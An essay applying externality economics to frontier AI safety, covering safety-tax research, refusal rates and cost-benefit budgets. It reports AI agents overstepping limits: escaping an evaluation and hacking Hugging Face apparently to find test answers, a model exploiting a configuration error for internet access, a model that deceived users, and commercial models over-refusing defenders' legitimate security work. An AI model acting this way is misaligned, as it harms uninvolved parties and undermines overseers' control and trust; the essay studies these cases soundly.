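# Efficiency, Safety and Externalities: Can Markets Regulate Frontier AI?

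## Who bears the costs of frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which can write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A small number of companies, called frontier developers, train these models and sell access to them. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their managers are under pressure from rivals when they decide how fast to build the next model, how long to test it and how much to spend on making it safe. If a model fails badly or a criminal uses it, the developer bears some of the damage. Other people bear the rest, and many of them never bought anything from the developer. How well markets can regulate frontier AI depends on how much of the damage falls on other people, and on whether anything obliges the developer to take that damage into account.

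### Private cost and social cost

Economists call a choice efficient, or the social optimum, if no other choice would leave a larger surplus of total benefits over total costs. It doesn't matter who receives the benefits or bears the costs, so a dollar that a bystander loses cancels a dollar that a shareholder gains. Ordinary trade often comes close to the optimum. A furniture maker pays for the timber, the labour and the workshop, and a buyer takes a table only if it is worth at least its price to him. A table that sells at a profit is therefore worth more to the buyer than it cost to make.

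This reasoning holds only if the seller pays all the costs. Arthur Cecil Pigou, a British economist of the early twentieth century, worked out what happens when the seller does not. Suppose a factory's smoke damages its neighbours' lungs. The owner pays for coal and wages, which are the private cost of the goods, but not for the damage. The social cost is the private cost plus that damage. The difference between the two is a negative externality, a cost that falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer. An owner who weighs revenue against private cost alone will make too many goods and buy too few filters, even if he is not callous. The optimal amount of smoke is still above zero, because the goods are worth something and removing the last of the soot is very expensive.

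An example with invented figures applies this to AI. A developer can release a model now, and customers will pay $900 million for it, though it is worth $1,300 million to them. There is a 1 in 100 chance of a serious accident, which would cost the developer $4 billion and outsiders $90 billion. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives the expected losses below.

| $ million | Developer's account | Society's account |
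|---|---|---|
| Value of the model | 900 | 1,300 |
| Cost of building and running it | −600 | −600 |
| Expected accident loss, developer | −40 | −40 |
| Expected accident loss, outsiders | 0 | −900 |
| Total | 260 | −240 |

The release earns the developer $260 million and costs society $240 million. Suppose that further testing, at $150 million, would cut the chance of an accident to 1 in 500. The testing would reduce the developer's own expected losses by only $32 million, so it would lower the developer's profit by $118 million. For society, the same testing would turn a loss of $240 million into a gain of $362 million. The externality therefore distorts both whether and how the developer releases the model.

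This result depends on the 1 in 100 probability. At 1 in 200, even the untested release would bring society a net gain of $230 million, and nobody can measure such a probability with any confidence. An opinion article in The National (2026), which applies Pigou's argument to AI, identifies this uncertainty as the main difference between AI and the factory. Smoke is local and visible, so an inspector can find the chimney, measure the emissions and eventually put a price on the damage. But the engineers who build frontier models cannot predict every way a model might behave, and the full social cost may become clear only after the model is in use.

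### Sorting the harms by who bears them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence review that drew on more than 100 experts, groups the risks of general-purpose AI by how they arise: malicious use, malfunction, and wider disruption of society. Grouping them by who bears the harm is more useful for analyzing incentives.

| Who bears the harm | Example | Economic category |
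|---|---|---|
| The developer | Clean-up after an incident, lost sales | Private cost |
| Business customers | A model's fault breaks a product built on it | Covered by contract, in part |
| Users | A person follows a chatbot's bad medical advice | Internality, if the user misjudged the product |
| Outsiders | Fraud, sexual images made without consent, break-ins at other companies | Negative externality |
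| Everyone | An AI-assisted biological attack, loss of human control over AI systems | Negative externality on a world scale |

The first row needs no correction, because the company that makes the decision also bears the cost. In the second, buyer and seller can negotiate who bears it. A bank that rents a model can ask for a lower price, a warranty or a promise of compensation, and a developer whose model fails too often will lose the account. But a contract can leave part of a harm unpriced even between companies that deal with each other directly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one provider sells a language model to several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally pushes those firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because it does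 not receive the full value that its safety work creates further down the chain. This result is theoretical, and the paper does not estimate how large the shortfall is in practice.

Costs to users are difficult to classify. Someone who knows that a chatbot makes mistakes, but uses it because it is cheap and quick, has accepted a risk in return for a benefit. Someone who trusts the chatbot more than it deserves bears an unforeseen cost. Economists call this an internality, a cost that users impose on themselves because they misjudge a product or their own behaviour. At least eight American states have sued OpenAI over harms that would fall into this category. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the states allege that ChatGPT hurts children and gives adults dangerous medical advice, and OpenAI replies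 that it has built in protections for children. Some of these suits also allege that the chatbot coached people to hurt others, and harm to those third parties would be an externality.

Outsiders have no contract to renegotiate or subscription to cancel. Bengio and colleagues give the example of sexual images made of a real person without her consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that doesn't appear in any developer's accounts. The last row differs from this one mainly in scale. A global catastrophe would also hurt the developer's own staff and shareholders, so a small part of the harm would fall on the people who made the decision.

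Job losses don't fit well in the table. The National lists them among the costs that AI companies pass to society, and they are a real cost to the person who loses the job. But when a cheaper method displaces a worker, other people gain from the lower price, and their gain may match or exceed the worker's loss. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, meaning one that works only through prices, and in the textbook case it does not make the outcome inefficient. Job losses can be a good reason for retraining or income support, but they are a weaker reason to think that developers build too much AI.

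### Benefits that developers do not collect

Externalities can also be positive. Broadly defined, a positive externality is any benefit for which the producer is not paid. One is consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its buyers and what they pay for it. Many textbooks count only effects on outsiders as externalities and treat buyers' surplus separately, but both affect the developer in the same way when the decision is all-or-nothing, such as whether to release a model. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use the leading AI systems every week, and if many of them would pay more than they do, the surplus is large. The other main benefit is research spillover, as when rival firms learn from a published method or scientists use a model to find something that other people then build on.

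Both effects give a developer too little reason to build and release, whereas the negative externality makes it too willing to do so. The invented case already includes $400 million of consumer surplus. Adding $300 million of spillovers turns the untested release from a loss of $240 million into a gain of $60 million. Anyone who uses externalities to argue for a slower pace has to show that the harms outweigh these benefits, not just that harms exist. The argument for testing is much harder to overturn. With the same spillovers, the tested release is worth $662 million, so the delay would have to reduce that value by about $600 million before skipping the test became the better choice.

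How much of the benefit goes to people other than the developers is disputed. The National expects the largest gains to come in science and medicine, and developers to capture much of them. If so, the positive externality is smaller than enthusiasts suppose.

### Why bargaining does not settle the matter

The British economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the parties to an externality can sometimes remove it by striking a deal, without government intervention. Suppose that smoke from a factory costs the laundry next door $100 a day, and that a filter costs $60 a day. If the law gives the laundry a right to clean air, the factory fits the filter, because buying the laundry's consent to the smoke would cost at least $100 a day. If the law gives the factory a right to smoke, the laundry offers it between $60 and $100 a day to fit the filter, and the factory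 accepts. The factory fits the filter either way, and the law decides only who pays for it. This result depends on both sides knowing who holds the right and on bargaining costing them almost nothing. Coase thought bargaining was rarely that cheap, so he held that the law's choice of who gets the right often matters in practice.

Diffuse AI risks meet neither condition. It is unclear whether people have an enforceable right that no company expose them to, say, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe. Even after harm occurs, Bengio and colleagues find it uncertain whether existing liability law suits AI. Victims may be unable to trace a harm to any particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across the developer, the firm that built the application, the firm that deployed it and the user.

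Bargaining would also be impractical. The potential victims of a global accident number in the billions and live under different governments, and some are not yet born. Each would do best to let others pay for a developer's restraint and benefit without contributing. If each had a veto instead, any one of them could demand a huge payment for agreeing. A deal with one developer would leave its rivals free to carry on, and a standing offer to pay for restraint would attract new companies seeking the payment. Outsiders could not easily check that a company had kept its side of the deal, and in the worst cases no court would be left to enforce it.

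Bengio and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis in their discussion of market failures. They write that private actors have fewer incentives to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that the resulting risk reduction may fall short of what society needs. They add that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor, and that harms may occur outside the country where a company built the system. They hedge throughout with words like "may" and "can", and they do not estimate the size of the shortfall. Their discussion summarizes other people's research, most of it on incentives and little on measured outcomes.

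*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. If that is right, part of the shortfall in safety arose because companies knew what to do but did not have sufficient reason to do it.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

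An incident in July 2026 provides real examples for most of the rows in the table. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, and had relaxed some of their safeguards for the test. A group of AI agents, which are models that act on their own over many steps, left the test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* that the agents were its own.

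Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, was the first to bear the cost. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Staff worked around the clock to rebuild the affected machines and replace the credentials, and the company brought in outside forensic specialists. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to such tests. Hugging Face also advised its users to replace their access tokens (the keys that let their software log in) and check their accounts, a small task that users are unlikely to bill anyone for. OpenAI found that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

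OpenAI also bore some of the costs. Forlini (2026) reports in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that the company spent 3 million hours of processor time on its investigation. Three outside experts valued this at between $4 million and $15 million, and Forlini considers about $7 million the safest guess, though OpenAI may have taken the computing power from its existing research budget. The company also slowed some research while it tightened security. The incident shows that an externality existed, but Hugging Face gave no figure for its own losses in its disclosure, so it is impossible to tell whether outsiders bore more of the total cost than OpenAI did.

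Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Forlini that he was "not really sure" why a frontier developer would not constantly monitor its agents' records, which he considers a basic precaution. The developer pays for this monitoring, but much of the benefit goes to companies like his. Security experts Forlini consulted are less hopeful. They expect intrusions to continue because nobody can foresee everything an advanced system will do. Both views may be right, since monitoring can shorten an intrusion that nobody foresaw.

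Other developers' models also affected Hugging Face. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Other companies' safety measures therefore hindered the victim of an attack. The staff then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Its developer's work thus helped an unrelated company respond to an emergency, which is a clear example of a research spillover.

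Other breaches occurred that year. Forlini reports that Anthropic later searched its own records and found three unrelated cases of its models doing the same thing. California, which sued OpenAI in November, alleges further incidents involving the code repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. No court has yet examined these allegations.

Conditions at Hugging Face were unusually good for the kind of bargain Coase described. There were two main parties, each knew who the other was, and the damage was modest. But the rights were unclear because, as Forlini notes, the law has not settled whether OpenAI's agents count as an extension of the company. OpenAI helped with the forensic work and gave Hugging Face access to its models for cyber defence, but did not list payment among its remedies. Delangue did not sue. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face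 is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, he asked OpenAI to publish the full record of what the agents had done and to commit $100 million worth of computing power so that the Hugging Face community could build defences. As of late July, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either demand. TechSpot suggested that it might be reluctant because agreeing could set expectations for how companies respond to similar incidents. Neither demand included anything for the users who had to replace their tokens or for the owners of the accounts on the four other services.

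## What safety costs an AI developer

Delangue thought that constant monitoring of AI agents was a basic precaution, but somebody has to pay for it. "Safety tax" is the usual term for what a developer gives up to make a system safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) traces the term to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and gives his 2019 definition as the marginal cost of deploying a system aligned with human values rather than an equivalent unaligned one.

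This tax can include the computing power (compute) and staff time a developer spends on safety, and the weeks it spends testing a finished model while rivals sell theirs. Safety training may make the model less capable or make it refuse legitimate requests. The developer also loses revenue if it delays a model, restricts who may use it or never releases it.

markovial and Dakara, in a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, describe the two extremes. If there is no tax, aligning a system costs no performance, and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. If the tax is at its maximum, alignment destroys all performance, and the only choice is between an unaligned system and none. They expect the truth to lie in between. Christiano's two responses to the tax are to find developers willing to pay it and to do research that lowers it.

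### The safety-performance frontier

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to divide it between making its model better and making it safer. Trager and colleagues (2021) call this the safety-performance tradeoff. Jensen and colleagues treat it as one example of a safety tax and write it as two equations:

p = B · y^β

s = A · x^α · p^(−θ)

Here y is the compute that the developer uses for performance, p, and x is the compute it uses for safety, s, which is the odds that the developer causes no disaster. A and B measure how productive compute is in each use, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow with compute. The tax depends on θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A high θ means a large tax. When θ is zero or below, there is little or no tax, which may happen where only safe products sell. The paper gives self-driving cars as an example.

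Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, so that four times the compute doubles either result. A developer that wants to double performance needs four times as much compute for performance. To stay equally safe, it also needs four times as much compute for safety if θ is 1, sixteen times as much if θ is 2, and only half as much if θ is −0.5. If θ is above 1, safety takes a larger share of the budget each time the model improves. Jensen and colleagues do not estimate θ, and they note that far less research exists on how safety grows with compute than on how performance does.

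In the equations, the developer already uses the best methods it has, but real developers may not. Each model that a company could build with its present budget and knowledge can be plotted as a dot on a chart, with performance along the bottom and safety up the side. The outer edge of the dots is the safety-performance frontier (unrelated to "frontier AI"). A company on this edge can gain safety only by giving up performance, but a company inside it can gain safety without losing performance, or gain some of both, by switching to a better method. New research moves the edge outward. A measured loss of performance is therefore a true tax only if no better method would have avoided it.

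### What safety training does to reasoning scores

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with the first comprehensive study of how training a model on human feedback affects its other abilities. They found that the training made the model somewhat worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. Merging models reduced the loss but did not quite remove it.

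Later experiments mostly use reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, for five rounds on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. It then measured the model's accuracy on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 harmful prompts. Training on short refusals cut harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%, but also cut average reasoning accuracy from 63.4% to 32.5%. Training on a second dataset, SafeChain, whose examples reason at length before refusing, lowered accuracy only to 56.3% but left harmful answers at 30.8%.

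Safety training with blunt refusals removed more ability than the reasoning training had added, leaving the model below the 40.8% it had scored before any reasoning training. The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors, so almost all of the tax was lost ability rather than compute.

Much of that loss seems to come from the choice of training text. SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's science test score by only about one point, and Huang and colleagues suspected the drop was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the examples. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the idea on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the first model. Ordinary training on each of three safety datasets lowered its average reasoning score from 57.8% to 18.5%, 21.1% and 40.7%. When the model restated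 the examples in its own words before training on them, the scores were 48.7%, 42.3% and 44.1%, the best of which was still nine points below the original model's. Average safety hardly changed, though with the blunt refusals the share of disguised harmful requests that the model handled safely fell from 98.8% to 91.2%.

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, found something similar with Qwen3-32B. Training on answers written by Claude, Anthropic's model, made Qwen3 less prone to self-interested misbehaviour in test scenarios but worse at graduate-level science. They then mixed in Qwen3's own answers to ordinary, unrelated instructions. This recovered most of the lost ability, and misbehaviour stayed low. Answers from another Claude model to the same instructions did not help. A developer that used the original recipe was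 therefore inside the frontier, and could have moved towards it for the price of some extra training text.

Their last experiment suggests that further training on harmless material could erase the good behaviour while leaving the model's abilities intact. A developer that keeps updating a model may therefore have to pay the tax more than once.

These experiments on reasoning models all used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers of its own, seems to weaken reasoning less. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that it improved both safety and reasoning in such models, whereas fine-tuning gave unstable safety gains and weaker reasoning. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025), Peng, Chen and colleagues started two models off with deliberately bad reasoning and rewarded them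 for recovering from it. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised safety scores by 12.3% on openly harmful requests and 21.0% on disguised ones, and raised helpfulness on harmless requests by 7.8%. Mathematics scores held up, but 3,000 of the 5,000 training prompts were mathematics problems. The experiment therefore shows that training on safety and mathematics together can preserve ability, but not that safety training alone would.

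Training a model to reason can also make it less safe. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the reasoning model gave harmful answers 60.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for its predecessor before reasoning training. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) argues that developers can avoid this damage too by training reasoning with rewards that a program can check, though its theoretical argument rests on assumptions that may not always hold.

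The largest test comes from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*. At each step of training, their method works out one change to the model that would improve safety, g_s, and another that would improve reasoning, g_r. If the two pull against each other, it removes the part of the safety change that opposes reasoning:

g = g_s − [(g_s · g_r) / |g_r|²] g_r

What remains is at right angles to the reasoning change, so a small enough step does reasoning almost no harm. Larger steps still can.

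On a 14-billion-parameter model, the average score for mathematics, coding and knowledge rose from 73.4 to 73.8, and on a 7-billion-parameter model it fell from 65.5 to 64.8. The team also trained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its score for safe reasoning rose from 47.1 to 78.4, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3. Sun and colleagues say the method effectively eliminates the safety tax. For the largest model, "nearly eliminates" would be fairer, and MMLU is the only test of ability in their main comparison at that size.

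These experiments cover only one kind of safety work, training a model to refuse harmful requests or behave well. The researchers used open models that they could retrain, and the reasoning tests did not include the long computer tasks that companies now sell AI systems to do. The experiments did not measure the money and time needed to monitor agents, secure a training system, protect a model from theft or look for dangerous abilities before release. This work does not necessarily lower benchmark scores.

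### Refusals of legitimate requests

A model can keep its reasoning ability and still become less useful because it refuses harmless requests. Sun and colleagues measured this by comparing several safety methods on a small DeepSeek model. Their test used harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

| Safety training | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests handled safely |
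|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3% |
| SAVeR², with harmless examples | 22.3% | 96.1% |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| SAVeR², without harmless examples | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| R1-Act | 49.3% | 78.8% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7% | 97.1% |

Four of the seven rows are inside the frontier because, for each one, another row has better results for both safety and refusals of harmless requests. These four are the untrained model, STAR-1, R1-Act and RealSafe-R1. SafeChain, for example, made the untrained model safer and less likely to refuse a harmless request.

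In the remaining three rows, the tradeoff gets steeper. Going from SafeChain to SAVeR² with harmless examples adds 37 points of safety and 20 points of refusals, or about half a point of refusals for each point of safety. Dropping the harmless examples adds only 3 more points of safety but 25 points of refusals, or nearly 9 for each point. Three rows from one small model can't establish the shape of the frontier, but they suggest that a developer could make the first safety improvements with almost no extra refusals, while the last ones would add many.

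Ordinary customers would get fewer refusals than the table implies, because few of their requests look dangerous. But those who do get refusals may have urgent work, as Hugging Face's staff did in July.

### Compute, staff and weeks of testing

The share of its compute and staff that a company devotes to safety would be the most direct measure of the tax, but the public data are very weak. The best-known figure is OpenAI's July 2023 promise to give a team working on the control of superhuman AI 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received close to that amount.

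Even if a company honestly reported how much of its staff and compute went to safety, the figures would be hard to interpret. An engineer who teaches a model to report its work accurately is improving both safety and the product, and a company could double its "safety staff" by changing job titles. The share of compute used for safety also depends on whether the total includes the machines that serve customers. The resources used by a single project are easier to estimate. Forlini estimates that the investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion used perhaps $7 million worth of computing time, and Sun and colleagues needed 1,024 processors to train their largest model.

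The cost of testing time depends largely on rivals. Suppose the model in the earlier invented example earns its $900 million evenly over 36 weeks, or $25 million a week. If a competitor's next model will end those sales on a fixed date, delaying release by four weeks for testing costs $100 million in revenue. If the sales start and end four weeks later, the developer loses only the interest on the delayed money, about $7 million at 10% a year. If an older model keeps selling during the delay, the developer loses only the difference between the two models' revenue.

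### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 several developers stopped profitable or promising work for safety, which gives some idea of what they were willing to give up for it. Heath (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had halted deployment-focused reinforcement learning, which prepares models for release, for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for several weeks.

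OpenAI paused work again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This pause covered training and internal use of its most capable models and lasted 11 days, with work resuming on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found ways to reach the live internet and to move between machines. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much web software relies on. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and now trains its frontier models without internet access. Some of the cost probably continues after the pause, since OpenAI's *Securing our frontier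 model training environment* describes an "offline world" that the company had to build for this training.

None of these accounts includes the cost of the pauses. Eleven days is 3% of a year, so if all the machines reserved for this work had stood idle for that time, OpenAI would have wasted 3% of their annual cost, in addition to any revenue lost because of delayed releases. Some of the machines were presumably running the break-out tests, which would make the waste smaller.

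OpenAI must have thought a pause would cost less than carrying on, but the pause could still have been expensive. Another escape would have been unusually expensive then. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* mentions that Florida was already suing the company and that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents.

The same article describes a costlier decision. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade to GPT-6 Astra, in October, but cancelled the launch after internal tests. The new model wrote better and handled complex jobs by itself. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, it was also less likely to give up when a task became hard. But it deceived users more often than its predecessor and did not reliably keep to what they had authorized.

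The cancellation cost OpenAI whatever GPT-6.1 Astra would have earned beyond the sales of the existing model. There seems to be no public estimate of that sum. The development cost is not a total loss, because OpenAI hopes to build later models on the same base. Some of the lost revenue might never have come in anyway, since customers might have abandoned a model that misreported its own work.

### Is there really a tradeoff?

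That last possibility leads to a serious objection to the idea of a safety tax. The argument is that aligned models are more useful and early testing prevents expensive failures, so a sensible developer would do the safety work anyway.

The first half is partly right. Few customers want an agent that lies about what it has done, and the better training methods improved safety with little or no loss of ability. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said of GPT-6.1 Astra that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". She wanted a model that respects its limits and keeps working when a task gets hard. A more persistent model may also be quicker to look for a way around a restriction, so the two qualities can be hard to train together.

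Jensen and colleagues point to another part of the tradeoff, which better training may not remove. Some performance comes from what the developer allows a system to do. A self-driving mode that works on city streets as well as motorways is more useful than one limited to motorways, but it costs more to make equally safe. Giving an AI agent internet access involves a similar tradeoff.

The argument from early testing depends on how much of a failure's cost the developer would pay. In the earlier invented example, the $150 million of testing would pay for itself only if an accident cost the developer at least $18.75 billion, rather than $4 billion.

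Developers may also overlook safety work that would pay for itself. The Singapore Consensus held that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and some of those methods may well have cost less than the incidents did. In those cases, the safety work has no net cost, and the developer needs better information or management.

But a company that knows its own interests will already have done the safety work that is profitable. The next piece of safety work will then cost the company more than it returns, even if safety work has been profitable on average. Christiano's definition concerns this marginal cost.

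## How much safety would be efficient

For society as a whole, a developer should keep spending on safety until the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm, including harm to third parties. Finding that point requires a dollar value for harms that have no market price, especially deaths, and an estimate of how much the spending would reduce those harms.

### Pricing a risk of death

Economists infer the price of a risk from the choices people make about small dangers, such as taking a riskier job for higher pay. Suppose that 10,000 workers each accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death in return for an extra $1,000. On average one of them will die, and together they receive $10 million. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. American government agencies use values of about $10 million or more when they write safety rules, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones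 (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*

At that value, removing a one-percentage-point risk of death is worth $10 million × 0.01, or $100,000, to each person exposed. For 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion, more than a year of national output. Removing a smaller risk is worth proportionally less. The table shows what a programme that cut the probability of AI killing everyone by a tenth would be worth to Americans, for several starting probabilities.

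| Probability of catastrophe | Value per person | Value to all Americans |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | $34 trillion |
| 1% | $10,000 | $3.4 trillion |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $340 billion |
| 0.01% | $100 | $34 billion |

If the programme removed only a hundredth of the danger, every figure would be ten times smaller. Even a very dangerous technology may therefore justify little safety spending if nobody knows how to make it safer, although the danger may then justify not using the technology at all.

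The $10 million figure comes from risks far below 1%, and the calculation becomes less reliable as the risk grows, because nobody can keep paying $100,000 for each additional percentage point. It also treats extinction as the sum of many individual deaths. Many people would consider it worse than that, since nobody would be left to rebuild and no later generations would be born.

How much those later generations count depends partly on discounting, which means counting a benefit for less the further in the future it is. At 3% a year, a benefit a century from now counts for about a nineteenth of its size, and at 1% for more than a third. Without discounting, almost any sacrifice today could seem worthwhile, because so many people could live in the future. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on reasoning that permits extreme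 sacrifices by the present generation. They also argue that governments don't need to, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending to guard against catastrophes.

### A budget for reducing the risk

Jones tries to turn the value of life into a budget. If the danger arises once in the next 10 to 20 years, paying $100,000 in instalments comes to roughly 5% to 10% of income a year, which is the most people should pay to eliminate a 1% risk. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%, though Jones doubts that this was the optimal amount.

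Since no budget would remove the whole risk, Jones adds a model of how much spending reduces it. In his central case, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Half of it cannot be removed at any price, and spending a full year's national output would remove half of the rest. He calculates that the best budget is 15.8% of output in each year of the decade. It falls to 8.3% if the risk is half as large, and rises to 29.5% if the planner also counts one future generation the size of the present one. Jones also runs the model 10 million times with random inputs, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best budget averages 8.1% of output. It is at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

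These budgets look too large by Jones's own arithmetic. Output per person is about $85,000 a year, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years comes to about $134,000. Removing the entire 1% risk would be worth only $100,000, and this budget removes a third of it. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft, which measures the value of a life in years of income but counts the decade of spending as if it lasted one year. When both are measured in years of income, the best budget in the central case is zero. Spending is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4%, or about 0.6% if the extra generation counts.

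The corrected budget is zero because the model assumes that spending a whole year of national output would remove only a quarter of the total risk. If the same reduction cost a tenth as much, the best budget at a 1% risk would be about 2% of output a year. Nobody has measured what it costs to remove a given amount of catastrophic risk, and the first projects are probably much cheaper than the later ones. The model ignores this difference, so it can give a budget of zero even when a few inexpensive precautions would be well worth having.

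### Faster growth against extinction

Spending on safety can lower the risk from AI, and so can forgoing some of the growth that AI would bring. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper published in a journal in 2024, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for that growth.

In his first model, AI raises consumption by g = 10% a year but carries a yearly risk δ of killing everyone. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as

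δ · v < g

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States v is now about 6, since a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 a person. If δ is 2%, the left side is 12%, and people should stop at once. If δ is 1%, the left side is 6%, and they should continue until growth has made them so rich that v reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and measure it with a number, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. With γ at 1, v reaches 10 only after 40 years, when people consume 55 times as much as today and have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, v reaches 10 after four and a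 half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the accumulated risk of extinction is 4%.

Jones's second model has a single gamble when AI arrives, followed by faster growth if everyone survives. These are the highest risks worth taking:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
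| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even infinite consumption justifies little risk when γ is 2, because well-being then has a ceiling. On the model's scale, a year of life is worth 6 at today's consumption and 7 at infinite consumption. Gaining one unit can't justify a large chance of losing the existing six, and ordinary growth would bring part of that gain anyway.

If AI halves the death rate, life expectancy in the model doubles to 200 years, and each added year is worth about as much as the years people already expect. The acceptable risk then rises to more than a quarter, even for cautious people. Lower discounting, which gives future people more weight, can reduce or increase the acceptable risk. In the infinite-consumption case with γ at 2, it cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves the death rate unchanged, because the future that extinction would destroy counts for more.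 If AI also halves the death rate, lower discounting raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because all later generations would live longer too.

Most economists who use these functions choose a γ above 1, and Jones finds the near-certain gamble at lower values unappealing. But he calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", and his models leave out the option of making AI safer before using it. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's models to allow a pause. Houlden's corrected code, from August 2025, shows that some pause is optimal for some input values.

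### When waiting brings information

A delay can also be worthwhile without making the technology safer, if people use the time to find out how dangerous it is. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), models an economy whose sectors can switch one by one to a new technology. In the model, the technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which would come after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors that had switched by then could not switch back. The damage per sector ranges from one to five times what the sector produces.

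The chance that a disaster is coming falls with each year that passes without one, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The least dangerous sectors should switch to the new technology first, and the others should follow increasingly quickly as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, but almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8%.

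In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly because the damage from misuse grows along with its abilities. Fast growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a delay of a few years sacrifices little by comparison. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefit. It also depends on the discount rate, which is 4% and must exceed the growth rate. At 3.8% growth, output a century from now counts for about 80% as much as today's, so there is little reason to hurry. The model cannot handle growth of 10%, as in Jones's paper. Acemoglu and Lensman describe their work as a first attempt and warn that the values of the inputs are hugely uncertain.

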